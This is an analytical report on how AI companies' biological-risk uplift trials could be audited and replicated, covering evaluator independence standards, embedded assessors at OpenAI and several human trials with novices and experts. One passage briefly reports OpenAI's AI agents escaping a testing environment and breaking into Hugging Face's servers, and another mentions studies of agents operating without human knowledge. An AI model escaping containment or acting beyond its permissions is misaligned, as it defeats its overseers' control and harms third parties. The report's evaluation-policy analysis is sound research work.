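METR obtained better terms for a different project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own confidential information and could leave the project without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

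Letting companies withdraw without public notice would be particularly damaging in an audit of human trials, because those with bad results could drop out and the public would see only the favorable audits.

OpenAI arranged a narrower review in 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. It trained versions to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, to estimate the worst that someone else could do with them. Three outside groups, including METR, commented on the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. Reviewing a method before release is useful because the company can still change it. But these tests had no human participants, so there were no participant records to check.

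SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report describes a fuller arrangement, in which an assessor receives all the nonpublic data behind a company's decision and can get follow-up questions answered. If the decision relied on a human trial, the data should include every participant's scores. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

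### AEF-1 and SecureBio's principles

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve research organizations that evaluate AI. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, founded and chairs it. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published its own principles, which go further. The table shows how SecureBio says it works and what a developer can still influence.

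| Issue | SecureBio's practice | What a developer can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No developer may control its research, organizationally or financially | Whether it invites SecureBio back |
| Payment | Sometimes takes money to cover costs, always discloses it, and never accepts payment that depends on the results | Whether a costly assessment can go ahead |
| Access | Requests versions without filters or trained refusals, and discloses what it received | Which versions it provides, and for how long |
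| Publication | Writes its own public reports and lets developers identify confidential business information for redaction | What it claims is confidential |

Developers may not use redactions to hide a model's performance or other unfavorable findings. SecureBio decides for itself which biological details are too hazardous to publish, sometimes after consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. It also states whether any redaction affects its conclusions. The same rule would work well for human trials.

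SecureBio says it will continue to publish reports "when necessary and helpful," which leaves room for assessments that the public never sees.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is too weak on conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the checklist covers whether staff currently work for the company they are evaluating, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous four years as relevant. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No" even though an evaluator was in talks with the company about a job.

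That gap matters, but the example is less damning than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's link for it leads to METR's own disclosures. Readers could discount the assessment because METR had told them more than the checklist required.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman's first post, makes the broader complaint that many of the Forum's members share funders and staff with each other and with the AI industry. These ties are a reason to want the underlying data, but they don't show that a particular finding is wrong. METR's criticism of the employee survey is hard to explain if METR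 simply wanted to please Anthropic.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. By September, several AI developers had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access."

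The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, sets out terms for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees doing similar work, private conversations with staff, and protection from retaliation. They could publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process. They would take no other significant business from the company and no payment that depended on their findings.

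Two weeks later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and said he was told the reason was "the way I communicated with METR." "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had written a joint letter denying any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and warning that the dismissals were making other employees afraid to speak up.

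OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or give specific reasons for them. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed.

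Either way, the dispute matters to anyone who hopes to audit a human trial. Staff who ran the trial know details that may not be in any file, such as a participant who dropped out or an afternoon when the block on chatbot sites failed. If they are unsure what they may tell an outsider, they will probably say less. A written list of what an auditor may ask, agreed with the company beforehand, would protect both the company's secrets and the employees.

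The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not end the work. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and has the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review on OpenAI's premises.

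The assessors have less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

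The four are there to examine how OpenAI's models behave and how the company monitors and restrains them, not human trials. But the arrangement shows that a company can let outsiders work with very sensitive material on its premises, which weakens the argument that a trial's rubric and scores are too secret for anyone else to see.

### How an audit of a trial could work

An audit could take several forms, and they would catch different problems.

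| Proposal | Problems it could catch | Cost | Risk to secrets | Dependence on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure data room | Wrong averages, missing participants, unexplained regrading | Days of expert time | Low if no files leave the room | The company chooses which files to provide |
| Observer during the trial | Cheating, unequal help for the two groups | Highest, because someone must watch the sessions | The observer sees the task but doesn't need the rubric | The company can limit what the observer attends |
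| Analysis agreed before unblinding | Tests or exclusions chosen to suit the result | Hours | Almost none | Low if an outsider holds the list of groups |
| Accredited auditors | Unqualified auditors and undisclosed conflicts | Shared across many audits | Depends on vetting | High if the company still chooses and pays |

In a secure data room, an auditor would read the protocol, rubric, chat logs and scores on the company's computers and take away only a short written conclusion. Recalculating the averages for a trial of 28 people takes minutes. Having a second biologist regrade a random sample of plans takes longer, but would show whether the grades depended on one grader's judgment. The auditor also needs some way to tell whether files are missing, and payment records help with this. If the company paid 35 people but reported on 28, it would need to explain what happened to the other seven.

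An observer could see what isn't in the files. For participants who work from home, screen recordings can replace a person in the room. The six control participants in the Mythos Preview virology trial each had 16 hours, so their recordings would total at most 96 hours. At $200 an hour, watching all of it at normal speed would cost $19,200, about a fifth of the cost of paying all 28 participants at that rate. A reviewer checking only for chatbot use wouldn't need a biology degree and could skip through much of the footage.

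For larger trials, an auditor could check a sample. Suppose 3 of 30 control participants secretly used AI, and the auditor watches the recordings of 10 of the 30, chosen at random. The chance that all three are among the 20 the auditor doesn't check is (20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28), or 28%. The auditor would therefore catch at least one 72% of the time. Participants who know about the checks may also be less likely to cheat.

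The least demanding proposal is to agree on the analysis before unblinding, when analysts learn which scores belong to which group. An outsider, such as a government institute, holds the list of which participants had access to the model. The company's analysts receive the scores with the group labels randomly shuffled, write the code to calculate the result, and decide whom to exclude and why. They then send the finished code to the outsider, who runs it with the real labels.

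In the Opus 4.5 virology trial, the uplift ratio fell just short of the criterion of 2, and leaving out a single assisted participant with a score below about 0.58 would have raised it above 2. A company might have a good reason to exclude someone, such as illness, but readers would trust that reason more if the company had recorded it before anyone knew how the exclusion would affect the ratio.

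Accreditation deals with who does the checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either evaluate their own models or select the outsiders who do. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarizes a workshop held by the EU's AI Office on what qualifications and independence evaluators should have. Researchers have proposed four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception, so that readers could tell a brief inspection from a thorough one.

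An accredited auditor of human trials would need to know experimental statistics as well as biology. Few people know both, and even fewer of them have no recent ties to an AI company. Vetting them for access to hazardous material would also take time.

Even an accredited auditor can lose a client by publishing bad news. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common assessment fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first members and provide some of the initial capital. The fund would make an auditor less dependent on any one company. But the Forum's members are the companies being assessed, so someone else would have to choose the auditors and set their fees.

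The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. An audit of a human trial could easily do this if the auditor confirmed only that the averages were correct and the company advertised the audit as proof that its model was safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. An auditor's statement should therefore list the records it covers and the questions the audit did not answer, such as whether a written plan is a good stand-in for an attack.

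Before recruiting anyone for its next trial, a company could announce the trial, name the auditor and give a date for the auditor's statement. It wouldn't have to reveal the task. If the date passed without a statement, outsiders would know that one was missing, so the company could no longer quietly drop the audit after seeing the scores.

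## Independent trials and reanalysis as replication

An audit can confirm that a company reported its trial accurately, but only another trial can show whether new participants would get the same result. Other researchers can repeat the original with the same task, rubric and model (a direct replication) or ask the same question with a different design (a conceptual replication).

No outside group seems to have published a direct replication of a developer's biology trial. Amazon retested its model under the same framework, as Gupta and colleagues report, but it ran the retest itself and had changed the model since the first test.

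### What a direct replication would need

To repeat the Claude Opus 4 trial, outsiders would need the participants' instructions, Deloitte's rubric and the version of the model that Anthropic tested, none of which is public. Similar participants would be easier to find, because Anthropic named the two firms that recruited them. New graders could regrade some of the original plans to check that they apply the rubric as Deloitte did.

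Money is a smaller obstacle. Paying 28 people, the number in the Mythos Preview virology trial, for 16 hours at $200 an hour would cost about $90,000.

The tested model also has to remain available. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that developers guarantee a fixed version throughout a study and let researchers use it in a secure setting, without releasing it publicly. The same arrangement would work for a helpful-only model.

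Even with full cooperation, a small replication might be inconclusive. If the ± figures in the Opus 4 trial are standard deviations, a repeat that also had nine people in each group could produce any uplift ratio from about 1.5 to 4.2 without differing significantly from the original 2.5, because both estimates would be uncertain. On the same assumption, a replication with the same averages would need about 110 people in each group to show that the true ratio was below Anthropic's lower threshold of 2.8.

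All the published substitutes are conceptual replications, and most of them tested something rather different from what developers test.

### RAND's red teams and the Los Alamos pilot

In an early plan-writing study published in 2024, the research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 red-team cells to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to Gupta and colleagues. If the models had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have arisen by chance about 64% of the time.

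Even if the main comparison included all 15 cells, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. The models also dated from the summer of 2023. The study is now mainly of historical interest, though people still cite it as evidence that chatbots add little.

Laboratory studies came later. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Over three days, they tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a human protein, and anyone who failed could try again.

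Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT had no effect, its users would have done at least that much better about 26% of the time. After two attempts, four people with ChatGPT had finished, compared with three without it.

The researchers published each person's daily results, so readers can check these totals. The table shows that two people in the internet-only group finished on their second attempt, but the text mentions only one. The difference probably comes from the final laboratory test, which found no protein in the samples from one of these two people and one of the ChatGPT users. If only confirmed protein counts, the result is three against two.

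Experts helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a prompt. A lone attacker wouldn't have this help, which also gave the internet-only group some of the guidance a chatbot might have provided. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that the task was too easy to show uplift well.

Their observations may be more useful than the scores. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk often gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 rarely made this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

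Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal statistical tests don't make sense for uplift studies because people and circumstances vary too much. They would rather record in detail how people use the AI. That is good advice for a pilot with ten people, but a company with a numerical threshold still needs an estimate of the effect, and large randomized trials are designed to handle variation between people.

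The Los Alamos laboratory's own research program funded the pilot. OpenAI provided access to its models, and two of its employees gave technical help. OpenAI has had a research partnership with Los Alamos since 2024, which the paper does not mention. The pilot may have grown out of that partnership, but the published information doesn't establish this.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

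Everyone first took a four-hour lesson on using language models, with no examples from the study. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The AI group could use current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' separate safety filters were off, but the researchers did not describe the models as helpful-only, so some trained refusals may have remained.

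Participants worked alone on five tasks. Three core tasks stood in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up and a measurement exercise. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

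The trial had many of the protections that are missing from developers' accounts. The control group used laptops and a network that blocked AI tools. Two staff members who knew which group each participant was in collected and shuffled the samples, and the assessors didn't know whose samples they were judging. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

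Active Site registered the trial publicly before it began, and registered a detailed analysis plan before anyone on the analysis team knew who had used AI. It made several changes, including one after the trial ended but before the analysts knew who had used AI. That change lowered the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original target, because participants had received too little material to reach the original target.

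The table gives the completion rates, most of them from Active Site's own summary.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

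The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so, and five without it. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI considerably lowering people's chances of completing the tasks and with AI more than doubling them.

The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, and planned the trial's size around completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The control group's actual rate was 6.6%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase from that to about 12%. The result therefore does not establish that AI didn't help.

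The results for the separate tasks are more informative. About 14 people with AI produced the virus, compared with nine without it. But only four of the 14 also assembled the DNA correctly, while five of the nine did, so difficulty with this one task cancelled the AI group's lead in virus production.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. More people completed the step with AI than without it in 21 of the 22. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a group with a few extra capable people would tend to lead on nearly all of them.

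To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

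The AI group's behavior suggests that some people didn't get the most out of the models. Forty percent of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

### How independent the trial was

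No developer ran Active Site's trial, but several were involved in it. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies fund, was one of three funders, alongside Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The trial is probably the larger study that Anthropic had said it would co-sponsor. Hong and colleagues thanked employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with its design and operations.

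An advisory board considered the risks of publishing and authorized publication. Two funders, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues wrote that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, but they did not say what would have happened if the board had objected to publication.

The public registration makes this less worrying, because a funder could not have hidden the trial or changed its main outcome without outsiders noticing. Active Site also published the analysis plan, the analysis code and the program that assigned people to groups. The paper's data statement does not list the chat transcripts or laboratory notebooks as available, and these would be harder to share without identifying participants.

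### Novices answering questions on a computer

*LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, found much greater uplift with models from the same period. In the study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scale AI has commercial ties to the industry because it sells data and testing services to AI developers.

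The blog post *Novice Uplift?* (2026) points out that the large published ratio, 4.16, comes from low scores, about 5% without AI and 17% with it. People with AI still got most of the questions wrong. These rounded scores give a ratio between 3.0 and 3.9, so the published ratio probably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people or questions.

The comparison with experts looks more alarming, because novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four question sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so novices who took longer would have had an advantage unrelated to AI.

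The design was also looser than Active Site's. Ten participants without a science or technical background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 each worked under only one of these conditions, usually on a single programming task. The researchers recorded all AI use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argued that most of the people answering written questions had little reason to cheat, because they were staff on hourly pay with no bonus.

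The researchers probably reduced the measured uplift by giving all the novices the key scientific paper for a long virology task, because AI could then no longer help by finding it. The task partly tested how well the novices could interpret the paper.

The models alone often outscored the novices they were helping, which suggests that the novices overruled good answers or asked for help badly. A developer that looks only at the assisted group's score could underestimate what a more trusting user would achieve. This may apply less in a laboratory, where a model can't do the physical work.

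Outsiders can repeat only part of the study, because some of its question sets are private. A few participants came across some of the public questions posted in full online, which shows why researchers keep others private. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and were confident that they complied. Claude Opus 4 came out partway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

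### What the transcripts revealed

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of Active Site's trial. They wanted to know whether the AI group had struggled because novices lack practical skill or because the models gave them bad advice. Completion rates can't distinguish the two, so the researchers used participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

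They concentrated on the DNA task, the only one on which the AI group did worse. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a collection of 17 and choose a method for joining them. A language model should be most useful for this kind of planning.

According to the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly. This suggests that the models had given people the information they needed, and that most people then failed in the lab work.

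But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in the last attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 had used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked.

| | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with a plan that could work | 56 | 29 |
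| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

The reanalysis nearly doubles the estimated success rate at the bench and makes lack of hands-on skill look like a smaller barrier. Bad advice had prevented some people from attempting an experiment that could work. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, but their count of requests did not show how much this mattered.

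Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as the highest possible success rate. People who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case the others would have succeeded less often even with a good plan. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have completed the task, compared with the control group's actual rate of 18%.

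The effect on the trial's main outcome would have been smaller. About ten people with AI produced the virus but did not assemble the DNA. If all ten had received a workable plan and 41% had carried it out, about eight people with AI would have completed the three core tasks instead of four. The difference between those eight and the five in the comparison group would still not have been statistically significant.

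Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, so the models' mistakes also don't show that AI made people worse at this task. Novices with only the internet had much the same trouble, and the models mostly failed to solve it.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. Greater uplift seems likely for the planning step, but a better answer helps only if the novice follows it and can do the work.

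Newer models are still unreliable at planning whole experiments. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tested models on complete plans for assembling DNA. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and failed 14 of the 50 protocol tasks on all ten attempts. Models could handle many separate steps but often made a mistake that ruined the whole plan. An experienced biologist would routinely check for such mistakes, but a novice might not know to.

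Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio also argue more generally against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Active Site's results partly support them, because more than half of the control group kept human cells alive using only the internet for help. But few people in either group completed all three core tasks, so difficulty with basic laboratory work still kept most novices from finishing within eight weeks.

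The original paper thanks two of the people who did the reanalysis, Mak for comments on the manuscript and Jon Sanders for help with the study. These ties may have made it easier to get the records, but they don't seem to have discouraged criticism, since the reanalysis disputed the original interpretation.

Developers have comparable records of their own trials. In the Mythos Preview virology trial, for example, every protocol contained critical failures. Transcripts could show whether the model suggested those errors or people ignored its good advice. The next model might not make the same errors, and people might learn with practice to follow good advice. An outside researcher could review the transcripts in a secure room and publish only the counts of each kind of failure.

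### Why the results differ

The results of these studies look contradictory when listed together.

| Study | Participants | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan an attack | Summer 2023 | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Groups of 8–10 | Plan to acquire a weapon | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 times the score |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Three days in a laboratory | ChatGPT o1 | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 on first attempt |
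| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | Several, mid-2025 | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | Several, mid-2025 | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 nonexperts, about a quarter on biology | Plan an attack | Unnamed Amazon model | No material uplift in biology |

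Much of the difference comes from the task. Both trials used Claude Opus 4, though Active Site's participants had other models too. Anthropic's trial scored plans with a rubric, which gives points for each good part even if another part would make the plan fail. Active Site's trial checked whether a virus sample met the target, with no partial credit. Its participants with AI got further through most tasks, so a rubric that rewarded each step would probably have shown some uplift there too.

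This also makes the ratios hard to compare. Active Site's ratio compares people's chances of success, while Anthropic's compares average points on a rubric, and neither can be converted into the other without knowing how often plans with a given score work. So although the top of Active Site's credible interval, 2.62, is just below Anthropic's lower threshold of 2.8, the laboratory evidence does not show that mid-2025 models are under the threshold.

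Participants differed too. Anthropic's virology trials used biologists with PhDs, who can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Active Site's participants were novices, who often couldn't do either. Uplift in one group is therefore weak evidence about uplift in the other, and the studies with novices can't confirm or refute the Mythos Preview result.

Safeguards seem to explain less of the difference between the two studies' results. Active Site had the developers' filters turned off and still found little uplift, while nearly 90% of participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. That figure relies on the judgment of novices, who may not notice when a model leaves something out. Even so, refusals can't explain why Active Site found less uplift, since its trial had fewer of them.

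A conceptual replication is most useful when it agrees with the original, because the finding then holds across different tasks and people. When it disagrees, readers can't tell whether the first trial was wrong or the new design measured something else. Active Site's result is a good reason not to treat a high score on a written plan as proof of practical ability. But it isn't evidence that Anthropic miscalculated its ratio or graded the plans badly, which only a direct replication could test.

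### Results that arrive after the model has changed

Active Site held the trial's last session on August 22, 2025, and the paper came out almost six months later, on February 18, 2026. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The reanalysis appeared more than 14 months after the last session, when the models in the trial were several generations old.

One of the trial's coauthors noted in a post published by METR (2026) that four new frontier models launched while the trial was running. The results would therefore have been slightly out of date even if they had been published on the trial's last day. Participants could use two of the new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as soon as they came out. This kept the trial realistic, but it means the result can't be attributed to any single model.

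Delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial finds that a model gives novices substantial help, a stronger successor probably will too, unless its safeguards are better. A finding of little help may not hold for the next release. The coauthor wrote that Active Site's result had led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The trial gave them reason to lower their estimates for mid-2025, but they needed an estimate for 2026 by the time they could read the paper.

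Researchers could shorten the wait by publishing their main result early. Active Site had written its analysis code before learning who was in which group, so it could have calculated this result soon after the last sample was graded. The result, published with the dates and names of the models, would have been useful even while the team was still checking the rest and considering what was safe to release.

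The METR post proposes a large trial about every six months, alongside quicker tests of each new model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. According to the post, a shortage of people who can run such trials is a greater obstacle than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing an additional model is relatively cheap once participants are in place, though that model would still need enough participants of its own to give a clear result.

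Active Site is already collecting more data. It expects a new 2026 study of novices to produce chat logs, notebooks and scores for research fellows to analyze, according to MATS's fellowship listing, *Active Site*. One proposed project would use these records to estimate how participants might have done with a different model. Another would build a simulated laboratory in which a new model chooses each step and gets the outcome that real participants got.

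A simulation could produce results within days of a model's release, and Romero-Severson and colleagues proposed something similar after the Los Alamos pilot. But the simulation would be least reliable when a new model's advice includes something no participant had tried. Researchers would need to check its predictions against later trials before a developer could rely on it in place of a trial.

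Periodic trials also depend on the company being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen the safeguards that day. As METR's post acknowledges, this doesn't work for a release that can't be reversed. People who have downloaded a model will still have it even if a trial published six months later finds that it is dangerous.
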